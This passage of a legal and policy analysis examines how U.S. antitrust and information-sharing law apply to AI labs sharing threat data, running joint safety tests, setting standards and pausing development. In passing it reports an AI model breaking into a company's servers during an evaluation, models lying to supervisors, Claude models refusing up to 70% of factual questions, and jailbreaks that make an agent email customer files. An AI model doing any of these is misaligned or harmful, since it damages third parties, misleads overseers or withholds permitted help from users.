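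The Act was still in force on December 8, 2026, three days before it was due to expire. That day the House introduced a spending bill with another short extension, as Matishak (2026) reports in *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve under House*. The House version of the annual defense bill includes a ten-year renewal, but the Senate version does not. Starks (2026), in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, attributes the omission to Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee and wants new limits on a federal agency he accuses of threatening free speech.

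If the Act lapses again, companies could still legally share threat data, but they would have to rely on the rule of reason and the 2014 statement, and would lose the right to early dismissal. Accounts differ on how much a lapse matters in practice. In Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), Michael Daniel, who leads an alliance of companies that share threat intelligence, says he has not seen "too much change," though the uncertainty may have put off newcomers. In Alger's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Temporarily Extended* (2026), Denis Calderone, an executive at a security company, says some organizations stopped sharing entirely during the 2025 lapse. Their accounts may differ because Daniel mainly sees companies that were already committed to sharing.

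### Whether the Act covers threats to AI

Congress wrote the Act with hackers and computer networks in mind. It plainly covers a report that someone broke into a lab's servers and copied its model weights, because the break-in is an attack on the confidentiality of stored information.

It is harder to say whether the Act covers distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. Labs do this with their own models, but an outsider can also do it without permission by sending a lab's model huge numbers of questions and training on the answers. The Act does not cover conduct that "solely involves a violation of a consumer term of service," and a distiller who opens one account, pays the bill and trains on the answers has arguably violated only such a term.

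An April 2026 White House memo, quoted by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, describes the kind of campaign that worries the labs, in which Chinese groups use tens of thousands of proxy accounts to avoid detection and use jailbreaks to expose proprietary information. The labs could reasonably argue that this is more than a breach of terms, and also that their contracts with businesses are not *consumer* agreements. An opponent would reply that the distiller only received answers the lab was selling, so nobody attacked the lab's computers.

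Jailbreaks raise a similar problem. The Act covers methods of defeating a "security control," which it defines as something that protects a computer system or the information in it. A prompt that tricks an AI agent into emailing a customer's files to a stranger defeats such a control. But the safeguard that stops a chatbot from explaining how to grow a pathogen protects the public, and a prompt that gets past it does no harm to the lab's computers. A lawyer could argue that the prompt compromises the integrity of the system, but I would not expect every judge to agree.

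The Act mostly does not cover signs of misaligned behavior. A model that lies to its supervisors, for example, has not attacked a computer system. The Act could apply if a model does attack one, as an OpenAI model did in 2026 when it broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation. The Act's definition of a threat refers to an "action" and does not require a human attacker.

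Commentators disagree about how well the current Act fits AI. Daniel told Roll Call that there is a good argument that its definitions already cover much of what AI needs, though he wants Congress to add distillation. *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a summary by Senator Schiff's office of a bill he sponsors, claims that AI threat-sharing has no equivalent protection at all. That claim is too strong for stolen weights and some distillation, but about right for misaligned behavior. Labs can still share information that the current Act doesn't cover, as long as the exchange would pass the rule of reason.

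### What the labs share now

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded in 2023. In March 2025 its members signed an agreement to share three kinds of information. The first is vulnerabilities, including jailbreaks and data poisoning, according to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes the other two as threats, such as the identity of possible attackers, and "capabilities of concern," such as a model's ability to help with biological weapons or act autonomously.

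This is in tension with Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, an August 2026 article arguing that fear of antitrust law is blocking a joint defense. Its best evidence comes from the Forum's own director, Chris Meserole, who told Congress that distillation had helped cut the American lead over foreign models from 12–18 months to 4–6 months. Each company sees only part of a distillation campaign, but Meserole said that antitrust concerns had made members cautious about even discussing how to spot these campaigns, and that they had not discussed countermeasures at all.

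That April, *Frontier Model Forum*, an online commentary that relays reporting by Bloomberg, had said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were already sharing detection methods, information about particular distillers and technical countermeasures. This conflicts with Meserole's account unless the three companies were working outside the Forum. His account deserves more weight because he runs the Forum and spoke later, while the commentary is secondhand.

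Antitrust is probably not the only obstacle. The article acknowledges that commercial pressure and personal rivalries may also keep the labs from cooperating. Much of its evidence about lawyers' advice comes from off-the-record remarks, and its authors have a stake in the matter, since they worked on a legislative proposal and their organization advised the sponsors of the resulting bill.

The labs seem too cautious about identifying distillation together, since comparing suspicious traffic patterns is close to what the agencies approved in 2014. Deciding together how to counter it is riskier, because the obvious countermeasure is to stop serving the distiller.

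### When sharing facts becomes a group boycott

A group boycott is an agreement between competitors not to deal with someone. One lab may generally close a customer's account for its own reasons, but if two labs agree to close it, Section 1 applies.

The closest precedent for labs jointly cutting off a company that copied their models is *Fashion Originators' Guild of America v. FTC* (1941). In the 1930s, designers of women's clothes agreed through a trade body not to supply shops that stocked cheaper copies of their work. The Supreme Court condemned the boycott and said it would have been unjustified even if every state had treated the copying as a legal wrong. Anyone challenging a similar boycott by labs would cite the case heavily.

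The labs would have a better precedent for sharing the facts. Cement makers used to promise builders a fixed price for the cement needed on a particular job. Some builders ordered the full amount from several makers and used the extra elsewhere. No maker could detect this alone, so the makers pooled their information and refused deliveries they did not owe. They also exchanged the names of customers who were late in paying. In *Cement Manufacturers Protective Association v. United States* (1925), the Supreme Court allowed all this. The makers had not agreed on who should get credit, and each decided for itself. A distiller that spreads its questions across four labs is acting much like those builders.

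Since *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), courts have mostly treated a joint refusal to deal as illegal per se only when powerful companies cut a competitor off from something it needs to compete. A company suspected of distillation, or training its own model on a lab's outputs, may well be a competitor, and only a few companies sell frontier models. The labs would answer that nobody needs to copy their outputs to compete.

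Suppose a lab traces a distillation campaign to 3,000 accounts. It can send other labs the network addresses, payment patterns and hashed prompts at low risk. The hashes let those labs check for matches without reading the text. Sending details of every large customer in Singapore and what each one spent would be closer to sharing a customer list. The lab should also check its contracts, because the 2015 Act does not release a company from promises to keep customers' data confidential.

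The other labs now search their logs. One closes the matching accounts, another limits them, and a third finds nothing suspicious and does nothing. These look like separate decisions. But if the labs' security chiefs agree during a call that none of them will serve the start-up behind the accounts, they have agreed to a boycott, even if the evidence against it is strong.

The case would be harder to judge if all the labs closed the accounts within an hour of the report, each knowing that the others had received it. The start-up would compare this to *Interstate Circuit*, where eight distributors acted on the same letter. The labs would cite *Twombly* and argue that each had an obvious reason of its own to stop someone from copying its model. They would face less legal risk if the report contained evidence but no recommendation, and if each lab recorded why it acted. These precautions would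 also help a start-up accused by mistake, which could otherwise lose access to every leading model in a day. If the government prohibited sales to the distiller, each lab could close the accounts to comply with the law.

Shared customer checks are easier to defend than a blacklist. Labs might agree to verify the identity of anyone who wants to send millions of queries a day. A court would probably apply the rule of reason, and the labs could point to the fraud the checks prevent. The labs would have more trouble if they used the checks to reject every customer building its own model, or also agreed on what to charge for verification.

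The Forum's third category, capabilities of concern, can involve unreleased products. Suppose a lab discovers that a model still in training can find a way around the screening that DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders. The lab can warn other labs about the method and give them a test for it without revealing when the model will come out, what it will cost or how it was trained. The warning should go to safety staff who have no say over releases. If the recipients respond by agreeing to hold back their own models, that agreement goes beyond sharing information. If a lab passes on what it has learned about a rival's unreleased model, it may also be disclosing a trade secret, which the 2015 Act does not excuse.

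Giving some companies early access to a dangerous model can also raise antitrust concerns. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a preview of its Mythos model to companies including Apple, Google and Microsoft so they could fix security flaws. Madhavi Singh, quoted by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, warned that this coalition "risks violating Section 1." The risk seems low if Anthropic alone chose the members, but it would be higher if the members had voted to exclude a competitor.

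### What the Banks–Schiff bill would exempt

On July 23, 2026, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced a bill to settle many of these questions. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) lists six risks: theft or distillation by hostile states, help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, serious harm to critical infrastructure, AI that weakens people's ability to oversee it, AI self-improvement that could lead to one of these harms, and vulnerability to unauthorized access.

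The bill's first exemption would let companies exchange information or assistance about a listed risk. The second would let them agree to delay or limit the development, release or use of AI, provided they first gave the Justice Department written notice of the risk and the planned restriction.

| Matter | Does the 2015 Act protect it? | Would the bill? |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of stolen weights | Yes | Yes, if a hostile state benefits or the theft risks another listed harm |
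| Reports of distillation | Disputed | Same conditions as for stolen weights |
| Jailbreak methods | Only some | Yes, if they risk a listed harm |
| Signs of misaligned behavior | Rarely | Yes, if human oversight is at risk |
| Joint refusal to serve a distiller | No | Unclear |
| Joint delay of a model | No | Yes, after notice |

Because of its conditions on distillation, the bill would probably not apply if an American start-up copied a lab's model to build a cheap customer-service bot. A private Chinese lab that copied a model might dispute that China's government owned, controlled or directed it, but the American labs could still argue that the bill applied because what it had copied was dangerous.

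The bill leaves it unclear whether labs could jointly refuse to serve a distiller. Its exemption for sharing information does not permit boycotts, but its exemption for delays and restrictions has no such limit, and labs could argue that a refusal limits the "use" of AI. Unlike the 2015 Act, the bill also does not name customer lists or future competitive planning among the things companies may not exchange. That would make it easier to share account details and warnings about unreleased models.

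In other ways the bill is less generous than the 2015 Act. It creates an affirmative defense, so the labs would have to prove that they acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of security, with at most an insubstantial part of their conduct serving any other aim. A product manager's email celebrating a rival's loss of access could badly damage that defense. The labs would probably have to go through discovery before a judge could rule on it, whereas the 2015 Act tells courts to dismiss protected cases promptly. Companies that receive information would need internal controls to prevent other uses. Even if the labs proved their good faith, the Attorney General could ask a court to stop them by showing that their plan was likely to make the listed risks worse overall.

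Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides introduced the same bill in the House, which sent it to the Judiciary Committee that day. FastDemocracy's tracking page, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), listed no further action as of late August. Unless Congress passes the bill before the session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

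## Joint safety testing, common standards and the clearance available now

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models, and both published their findings in August. Neither company promised to change or delay a product, and this kind of cooperation carries little antitrust risk. The risk grows when companies that wrote a test together also enforce it.

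### The 2025 joint evaluation

OpenAI (2025) tested two of Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. It checked whether they would put a developer's instructions above a user's, resist jailbreaks, avoid making up facts, and refrain from scheming. The Claude models were strong at putting the developer's instructions first, but they did worse than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini on jailbreaks. They refused to answer as many as 70% of factual questions, which prevented some errors but made them less useful. According to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*, Anthropic tested OpenAI's models for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), self-preservation, whistleblowing and willingness to help people misuse them.

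OpenAI accessed the Claude models through a public interface, as a customer would. The labs needed each other's consent mainly to relax some external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. That seems unlikely to give anyone grounds to sue. The tests did not require the labs to discuss prices or release plans, and customers got a free comparison of competing products.

The labs tested only models they had already released. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests that this was "potentially" because they feared that work on unreleased models would attract regulators. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) repeated the suggestion in a comment to the antitrust agencies. Neither quotes anyone at either lab giving that reason, so it remains a guess, though a reasonable one, since Anthropic has said that clearer antitrust rules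 would help determine whether and how labs can work together on safety standards.

Commercial caution explains the limit at least as well. A competitor that tests an unreleased model learns what is coming and how good it is. Relations between the two companies were also strained. Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude over an alleged breach of contract. The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach* reports that Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety evaluations.

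Testing unreleased models would add some legal risk. A lab that learned its competitor's next model was still failing basic tests could slow work on its own next model or charge more for its current one. The labs could reduce this risk by using testers who have no part in product decisions, or by sending both models to an outside evaluator so that neither lab sees the other's. With those precautions, a court would very probably apply the rule of reason, and the labs would have a good chance of winning.

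### What the research statute offers

In the early 1980s, American companies complained that the threat of treble damages discouraged them from doing research together, while their Japanese competitors did so with government support. Congress responded in 1984 with the National Cooperative Research Act. In 1993 it extended the law to joint production and renamed it the National Cooperative Research and Production Act.

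The Act requires courts to judge a qualifying joint venture under the rule of reason, even if the companies never tell the government about it. If they notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing a written agreement, a plaintiff who wins can recover only its actual losses, plus interest and legal fees, instead of treble damages. A plaintiff who brings a frivolous case may have to pay the defendants' legal fees.

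Both protections extend to claims under state antitrust laws. Unlike a federal agency's approval, they would therefore apply in a suit by California's attorney general or by a class of customers under the Cartwright Act, and they don't depend on who runs the agencies.

The Act defines a joint venture broadly enough to include experiments, prototype testing and the exchange of research information, and the partners don't have to form a new company. Felstead thinks that a carefully drafted safety project could qualify. An earlier paper, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025), lists projects that labs might share, such as pooling computing power for safety work or building models together for use in safety evaluations. Both look like the kind of research that Congress intended the Act to cover.

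Even within a genuine research project, the Act does not protect dividing up markets, restricting what each partner makes or sells outside the venture, or exchanging prices, costs or sales figures that the project does not reasonably require. If two labs tested each other's next models, the Act could cover the testing but not a promise to hold both models back until the tests were over. A court would judge that promise under ordinary antitrust law, possibly as illegal per se.

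Partners also generally cannot rely on the Act if they restrict each other's research with third parties, unless they reasonably need the restriction to protect the venture's results or the secrets they contributed to it. The two labs in the earlier example of a shared deception detector would need such a reason for their exclusive terms.

When labs file a notice, the government publishes their names and the venture's general aims in the Federal Register, but they don't have to reveal their test methods. MLCommons, a consortium whose founders include Google and Facebook, publishes benchmarks for the speed and safety of AI systems and has filed notices under the Act since 2020. Two labs planning a second joint evaluation could file one for little more than the cost of a lawyer's time.

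### The gap in the 2004 law

In 2004 Congress extended the same protections to organizations that write technical standards. To qualify, an organization must develop voluntary standards by consensus, with open procedures, a balance of interests, due process and a way to appeal. The Frontier Model Forum would probably not qualify in its present form, because its members are all large AI developers.

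The organization's protection does not extend to the companies that help write a standard. Congress wanted to keep nonprofit standards bodies from going bankrupt over their members' misconduct, but saw no reason to be as generous to members who stood to profit. If fifteen AI developers wrote a test for bioweapons risk through a qualifying organization, and a start-up later proved that the three largest had rigged it, the organization would owe the start-up its actual losses, while the three labs could owe three times that amount.

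Former FTC general counsel Alden Abbott argues in *Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors* (2026) that the principles behind the 2004 law fit AI well, and points out that AI companies may need common methods for testing models and common categories for reporting incidents. But the law mostly reassures the organization that hosts the meetings, more than the labs that attend. Labs could partly address this by doing the research behind a test in a separate joint venture, notifying the agencies of it, and leaving the standards organization to decide whether to adopt the result.

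### How a safety standard becomes unlawful

For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked a panel of antitrust experts about cooperation on AI safety. One warned of a long history of industries "setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications." Three Supreme Court cases, each involving products that can cause building fires or explosions, show how this can happen.

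The first, *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas Light & Coke* (1961), was about a ceramic gas burner for heating homes. The American Gas Association, whose members included gas utilities and makers of competing burners, tested it twice and refused to approve it. According to the inventor's company, the tests had no objective standard, its competitors influenced the results, and the utilities then refused to supply gas for the burner. The trial court dismissed the case, but the Supreme Court revived it. The company had alleged a group boycott, since few people would buy a burner they couldn't get gas for.

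AI developers need computing power as much as burners need gas. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, develop their own models, and rent computers to other developers. If they agreed not to host any model that failed a Forum test, a developer whose model failed would have a claim much like Radiant's.

In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), a competitor got to interpret a fair safety standard. The society publishes a boiler safety code that most states have written into law. McDonnell & Miller dominated sales of a device that shuts off a boiler's fuel when the water runs low, until Hydrolevel began to sell one with a time delay. A vice president of McDonnell & Miller was also vice chairman of the relevant committee at the society. He and the committee's chairman helped write a letter asking the society about time delays. The chairman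 then drafted the reply, which went out on the society's letterhead and implied that such devices were unsafe. McDonnell & Miller's salespeople used it to discourage Hydrolevel's customers.

The Court held the society liable even though it had not approved the scheme or gained from it. Customers had believed the letter because it carried the society's name, and the society was in the best position to stop its volunteers from misusing that name. An AI testing body would face the same risk of liability if an engineer on loan from one lab decided whether another lab's model had passed.

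*Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988) arose from a 1980 vote at the National Fire Protection Association, which publishes an electrical code that many governments adopt. Members voted on whether the code should approve plastic conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires. Makers of steel conduit had recruited 230 people, paid for them to join the association and attend its annual meeting, and told them how to vote. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390.

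A maker of plastic conduit sued and won. The steel company argued that it had only been trying to influence governments, which antitrust law allows. The Court rejected this argument because a private association whose members have money at stake is not a legislature. The steel makers had technically followed the association's rules, and its open membership had made their plan possible. Open membership therefore doesn't protect a lab consortium if a few rich members can pay for enough votes.

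*Northwest Wholesale Stationers*, the 1985 boycott decision, limits these principles. A purchasing cooperative of about 100 office-supply stores had expelled a member without an explanation or a hearing. The Court said the missing hearing did not make the expulsion illegal per se without proof that the cooperative had market power or controlled something essential. A lab consortium could be fairly informal while few people cared about its seal of approval, but it would have to be much more careful about whom it turned away if hospitals and banks stopped buying models without the seal.

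By contrast, an organization that only gives its opinion runs little antitrust risk. In 1980 the American Academy of Ophthalmology called a new operation for nearsightedness experimental and urged patients and doctors to be cautious until researchers knew more. Eight eye surgeons sued. In *Schachar v. American Academy of Ophthalmology* (1989), Judge Easterbrook ruled for the Academy because it had not stopped anyone from performing the operation, and surgeons who disagreed could publish their own evidence.

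### Writing a test that would survive a lawsuit

These cases suggest that labs that want a common safety test should publish the criteria in advance and measure what a model does, not how its developer built or distributed it. For example, a test that fails any model from which ordinary users can get working instructions for a nerve agent would treat every developer alike. But a rule that fails any model whose weights the public can download would exclude a class of competitors, much as the steel makers tried to keep out plastic. The labs might have a good safety reason for that rule, since nobody can recall weights once they are downloaded, but they would also profit from it, so they would need strong evidence to justify it.

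Membership should be open, with votes balanced between large labs, small developers, customers and independent scientists, so that no group can win a vote by bringing more people. The consortium should hire testers who don't work for any competitor, and let a developer appeal to someone who took no part in the original decision. If the test costs $3 million to run, the consortium should also offer small developers a cheaper way to take it, or the cost will look like a charge for entering the market.

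Above all, the test should be voluntary. Each lab should decide for itself whether to run it, and each customer or cloud company should decide for itself what to make of the score. Abbott would give safety standards generous protection, but not if they include rules that shut competitors out without a technical justification or exchanges of sensitive information that the project doesn't need. For example, the people who write the test have no reason to discuss release dates.

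These precautions would make a lawsuit harder to win, but they could not prevent one. Keeping the tests voluntary also makes them less protective, because the developer with the most dangerous model may refuse to take them.

### A shared danger threshold

Suppose six labs agree on a danger threshold for biology. A model crosses it if people with no scientific training, using the model, score as well as professional virologists on a test about handling dangerous viruses.

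In the advisory version, the labs publish the threshold and an independent evaluator reports which models have crossed it, but no lab promises to act on the result. This resembles the Academy's warning about eye surgery. A developer whose sales fell after a bad report could sue, but it would have to show that the test had harmed competition across the market. The labs could answer that the report gave buyers true and useful information.

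The labs' behavior could still make the advisory version riskier. If three labs withdrew models on the same afternoon because the models had crossed the threshold, they would invite the same suspicion as labs that all cut off a distiller within an hour. At meetings about the test, nobody should ask what the others will do if their models fail.

In the binding version, each lab promises the others that it will not release a model above the threshold until it has fixed the problem. The research is the same, but the labs have now agreed on what they will sell and when. The research statute would not protect that promise, and a court might treat it as an output restriction between competitors. A lab can still make the promise to the public on its own, and a law imposing the threshold would make an agreement unnecessary.

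An intermediate option is for the labs to promise one another to run the test and publish the score before every release, but remain free to release a model that fails. A court would probably apply the rule of reason. A three-day test would hardly affect output. But if the only approved evaluator had a four-month waiting list, the promise would delay every new model by four months, and a plaintiff would argue that the labs had in effect agreed to a pause. The labs could avoid this by approving several evaluators and letting a lab go ahead if none could start within two weeks.

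### Asking the government first

Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing routes give labs more room for joint safety work than the debate over an antitrust exemption suggests. Besides using the research statute, labs can describe a plan to one of the federal agencies and ask whether it would object.

The Justice Department answers such requests with a business review letter. The companies must describe conduct they have not yet begun and supply any documents the department asks for. The department can then say that it does not intend to challenge the plan, say that it might, or decline to answer. It publishes both the request and its reply. ProMarket proposed the procedure as a check on the companies that had early access to Anthropic's Mythos model. It reports that the most common requests concern joint ventures and the sharing of business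 information, so a request about a joint testing program would be fairly ordinary.

The department can answer quickly if it wants to. At the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, it promised to answer requests about public health within seven days of receiving the information it needed. In July 2020 it cleared a plan by six drug companies to share information about their capacity to manufacture antibody treatments, but not their prices, before anyone knew which treatments would work. Because the plan was meant to increase supply, it is a good precedent for labs that want to share testing equipment, but a poor one for delaying models.

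A favorable letter makes a federal case very unlikely. The department has never brought criminal charges over a plan it had cleared after full and truthful disclosure, according to its regulations. But the letter states only what the department intends on the day it signs, and it does not bind states, researchers or customers. It also covers only the plan the companies described. If the department cleared a program of voluntary tests and the labs later agreed to withhold models that failed, the letter would not cover that agreement.

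The department can also change its mind. In 2015 it told IEEE, the engineering association behind the Wi-Fi standard, that it did not intend to challenge the association's new patent rules. In 2020, under a different administration, it withdrew much of that support in a second letter, which the next administration downgraded in 2021. The department's 2020 letter on Avanci, which licenses many owners' 5G patents together, is more encouraging for the labs. ICLE notes that the department thought the platform unlikely to harm competition, partly because each owner could still license its patents separately. Labs could include a similar safeguard by leaving every participant free to run other tests and publish its own results.

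The department's response to a request from AI labs is hard to predict. In April 2026 Omeed Assefi, then acting head of its antitrust division, said that the risk of unlawful information sharing and collaboration in AI was "something we talk about every single day," according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). Law360's *Woodward Running DOJ Antitrust Division Alarms Observers* reports that Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward took over direct oversight of the division without a formal announcement. A top American official seems to invite such requests, saying that enforcers need to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether they are a problem, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

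The FTC's commissioners can issue an advisory opinion when a question is new or important, and its staff can answer more routine questions. If the commissioners approve a company's plan and later change their minds, the FTC will not take action over what the company did in good faith, provided that the company disclosed all the relevant facts and stops promptly when told to. A staff opinion does not bind the commissioners. Neither kind of opinion prevents a lawsuit by the Justice Department, a state or a private plaintiff.

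### The guidelines that companies lost

Labs that didn't want to ask for individual clearance could once consult the agencies' 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors. According to *DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input on New Competitor Collaboration Guidance*, the guidelines explained how the agencies defined markets, weighed harms against benefits, and distinguished cooperation from collusion. They also included two safe harbors relevant to AI labs.

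The first safe harbor covered collaborations whose participants together had no more than 20% of each affected market. It would probably not have helped OpenAI and Anthropic, because two leading labs could easily exceed that share. The second covered research and generally applied if at least three other independent groups had the resources and incentive to do comparable work. A joint safety project between two labs might have met that condition, since Google, Meta and several other companies could do similar research. Neither safe harbor applied to agreements that are illegal per se, so they would not have protected a bare agreement to delay models.

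The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 because they thought the text had fallen behind later court decisions and relied on outdated methods, according to Cadwalader's *In a Once-in-a-Generation Opportunity, the FTC and DOJ Seek Public Comment*. ICLE reports that they also objected that the safe harbors had no basis in the antitrust statutes. It answers that the safe harbors never changed the law and only told companies which cases the agencies were unlikely to bring. ICLE's argument is stronger, because an agency with limited staff has to choose which cases to bring and can make those choices public. But the labs lost less than their complaints suggest, because the guidelines never bound courts or private plaintiffs, and the rule of reason applies to joint testing with or without them.

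On February 23, 2026, the agencies opened an inquiry into whether to write new guidance. The Justice Department (2026) said the aim was to promote "certainty and competition." The FTC asked for comments by April 24. The Competitive Enterprise Institute asked for safe harbors for AI safety and cybersecurity, and ICLE recommended a new 25% safe harbor for joint research, though two leading labs might also exceed that threshold. As of early December 2026, the agencies do not appear to have published even a draft, so labs have no replacement to rely on.

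| Route | What it protects against | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Research venture that has notified the agencies | Per se treatment and treble damages, under federal and state law | Suits for actual losses; limits on the labs' own products |
| Qualifying standards organization | The same, for the organization | Treble damages against labs that take part |
| Business review letter | In practice, a Justice Department case | States, private plaintiffs, a change of policy |
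| FTC commission opinion | FTC action over past conduct in good faith | Everyone else, and future conduct if the FTC withdraws it |
| FTC staff opinion | Little, beyond showing the staff's view | Everyone, including the FTC |
| 2000 guidelines | Nothing since December 2024 | Everyone |

No business review letter or FTC opinion published by early December 2026 appears to concern safety cooperation between frontier labs. A request could be pending without the public knowing, because the Justice Department normally publishes a request only with its answer. AI companies are known to have sought much broader protection. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that they approached both Congress and federal regulators about an exemption that would let them slow development together.

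The labs may have good reasons for not using the narrower routes. A public refusal from the agencies would be worse for them than no answer, and their lawyers may think joint testing is safe enough without a business review letter. But a lab that says antitrust law keeps it from testing a competitor's unreleased models would be more convincing if it had asked the agencies for clearance. Most of the experts on the Chamber's panel opposed a formal exemption, and several recommended guidance from the agencies. Two suggested business review letters, though one of them wished for more confidence in the agencies that would write them.

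## Whether labs may agree to slow or pause development

A joint pause is the kind of cooperation most likely to break antitrust law, and it may also be the kind most wanted by people who fear that AI is advancing faster than safety research. A lab that pauses alone mostly falls behind its competitors. In a 2026 essay quoted by Felstead, Anthropic argued that a unilateral pause "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation the company thinks is missing. Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with dangers from powerful technologies, asked all labs to pause training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no lab paused.

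Suppose that five labs now sign a contract not to train anything more capable than their current best models for six months. The argument that they are breaking Section 1 has four premises:

1. The pause is an agreement between competitors.
2. It limits what they produce or invent.
3. Agreements between competitors to limit output are illegal per se.
4. Safety is not a defense.

If all four are true, the labs lose, and the judge never has to hear evidence about how dangerous the models are.

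### Whether a pause is an agreement that limits output

A signed contract to pause development would prove that the labs had an agreement, and encouragement from government officials would not make that agreement lawful. In 1940 the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of oil companies that had jointly bought surplus gasoline to support its price, although the companies said federal officials had known about the plan and gone along with it.

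The labs have a stronger argument about output. They would keep selling their existing models and could use the chips set aside for training to serve more customers, so prices might even fall. But customers also want better models. Felstead cites an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI models, that the length of the software tasks AI can complete doubles roughly every four months. If that rate applied directly, a six-month pause would leave customers with models that could handle tasks only about a third as long as they could have without the pause.

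The labs could also argue that their researchers would spend the six months on safety, so the pause would redirect innovation rather than reduce it. A plaintiff would answer that competitors are not supposed to decide together what to invent.

### Whether the per se rule applies

The case usually cited for the per se rule on output is *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), in which the Supreme Court wrote that judges "ordinarily" condemn output limits between competitors as illegal per se. The NCAA had capped the number of college football games on television, and the universities of Oklahoma and Georgia sued. The Court applied the rule of reason instead of the per se rule because colleges cannot offer football at all unless they agree on some things, such as the size of the field. It still struck down the cap, without needing a detailed study of the market.

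That reason for leniency would not help the labs much, because AI models can be sold whether or not the labs agree to pause. The labs would do better to cite *Alston* and argue that judges have too little experience with safety pauses to condemn them outright. In a longer paper, Felstead also treats inexperience as a possible ground for avoiding the per se rule. The main obstacle to this argument is *Arizona v. Maricopa County Medical Society* (1982), in which doctors who had agreed on maximum fees argued that courts knew too little about health care to condemn the agreement outright. The Supreme Court replied that it did not have to justify the per se rule again for every industry.

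The labs would have to convince a judge that a safety pause is a new type of agreement, not just an old type in a new industry. A flat six-month halt would probably not persuade the judge. A pause that starts when a model fails a published test and ends when its developer fixes the problem has a better chance, because ordinary cartels do not work that way. Even if the judge agreed, the labs would only get a fuller hearing, and they could still lose, as the NCAA did after getting one.

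### What the engineers' case decided

The leading decision on safety as a defense is the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics forbade members to discuss prices with a potential customer until the customer had chosen an engineer. The ban applied even to simple jobs and expert customers. The society argued that competitive bidding would lead to inferior engineering and endanger the public.

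The trial judge made no findings on whether that was true, and the Supreme Court agreed that none were necessary. Under the rule of reason, a court asks whether an agreement promotes or suppresses competition. The society was arguing that competition itself was unreasonable, which the Court called "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act." Labs could have excellent evidence that racing is dangerous, and a judge would still have to treat it as irrelevant.

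The ban was much broader than the danger because it applied even to trivial jobs. The labs could point out that their pause, by contrast, covers only the most capable models. That would make them more sympathetic defendants, but the Court's reasoning did not depend on the ban's breadth.

After the decision, any engineer could still refuse to bid. *The United States Supreme Court Decision* (Quinn, 1980) explains that the society merely could not stop members who wanted to. The Court also accepted that ethical rules may regulate and promote competition, and it let the society ask the trial judge to approve a narrower rule against deceptively low bids. A similar rule for AI might forbid labs to advertise a model as safe without publishing its test results. This would help buyers compare models, but it would not stop anyone from training one.

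Justice Harry Blackmun, joined by William Rehnquist, agreed that the ban was illegal but did not want to prohibit every professional rule that reduces competition. The labs could quote this concurrence, though it had only two votes and concerned professions with long traditions of self-regulation.

The Supreme Court also upheld an order barring the society from issuing any official opinion that competitive bidding was unethical, and rejected the society's argument that this violated its freedom of speech. If a court found that the labs' trade body had organized an illegal pause, it might restrict what the body could officially tell its members about racing.

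A similar defense failed in *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986). Dentists had jointly refused to send X-rays to insurers, who wanted them to check whether treatments were necessary. The dentists said that insurers would misread the X-rays and deny patients care they needed. The Court declined to apply the per se rule but ruled unanimously against the dentists, reasoning that competitors may not jointly withhold what customers want on the ground that customers will choose unwisely. Plaintiffs would cite this case against labs that agreed to withhold a capability because customers might misuse it. The labs could answer that the dentists claimed to protect their own patients, whereas a pandemic caused by misuse of a model would also kill people who had never used one.

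The Court was stricter in *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), the case about defense lawyers who refused appointments until their pay rose. Even assuming that the old pay was too low and that the raise improved poor defendants' representation, the Court held the boycott illegal per se. It compared the per se rule to a ban on stunt flying over crowded places, which applies even to a skilled pilot who hurts nobody. When the lawyers argued that they were only trying to get the city to change its law, the Court answered that they could campaign together for the change but could not use a boycott to get it. Likewise, labs may jointly ask Congress for a mandatory pause, but they may not jointly stop work to pressure Congress into passing one.

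In *Alston* (2021), the Supreme Court confirmed that courts should leave such social goals to Congress. The majority in each of these cases would probably have rejected "the world will be safer" as a complete defense.

### Arguments the labs could still make

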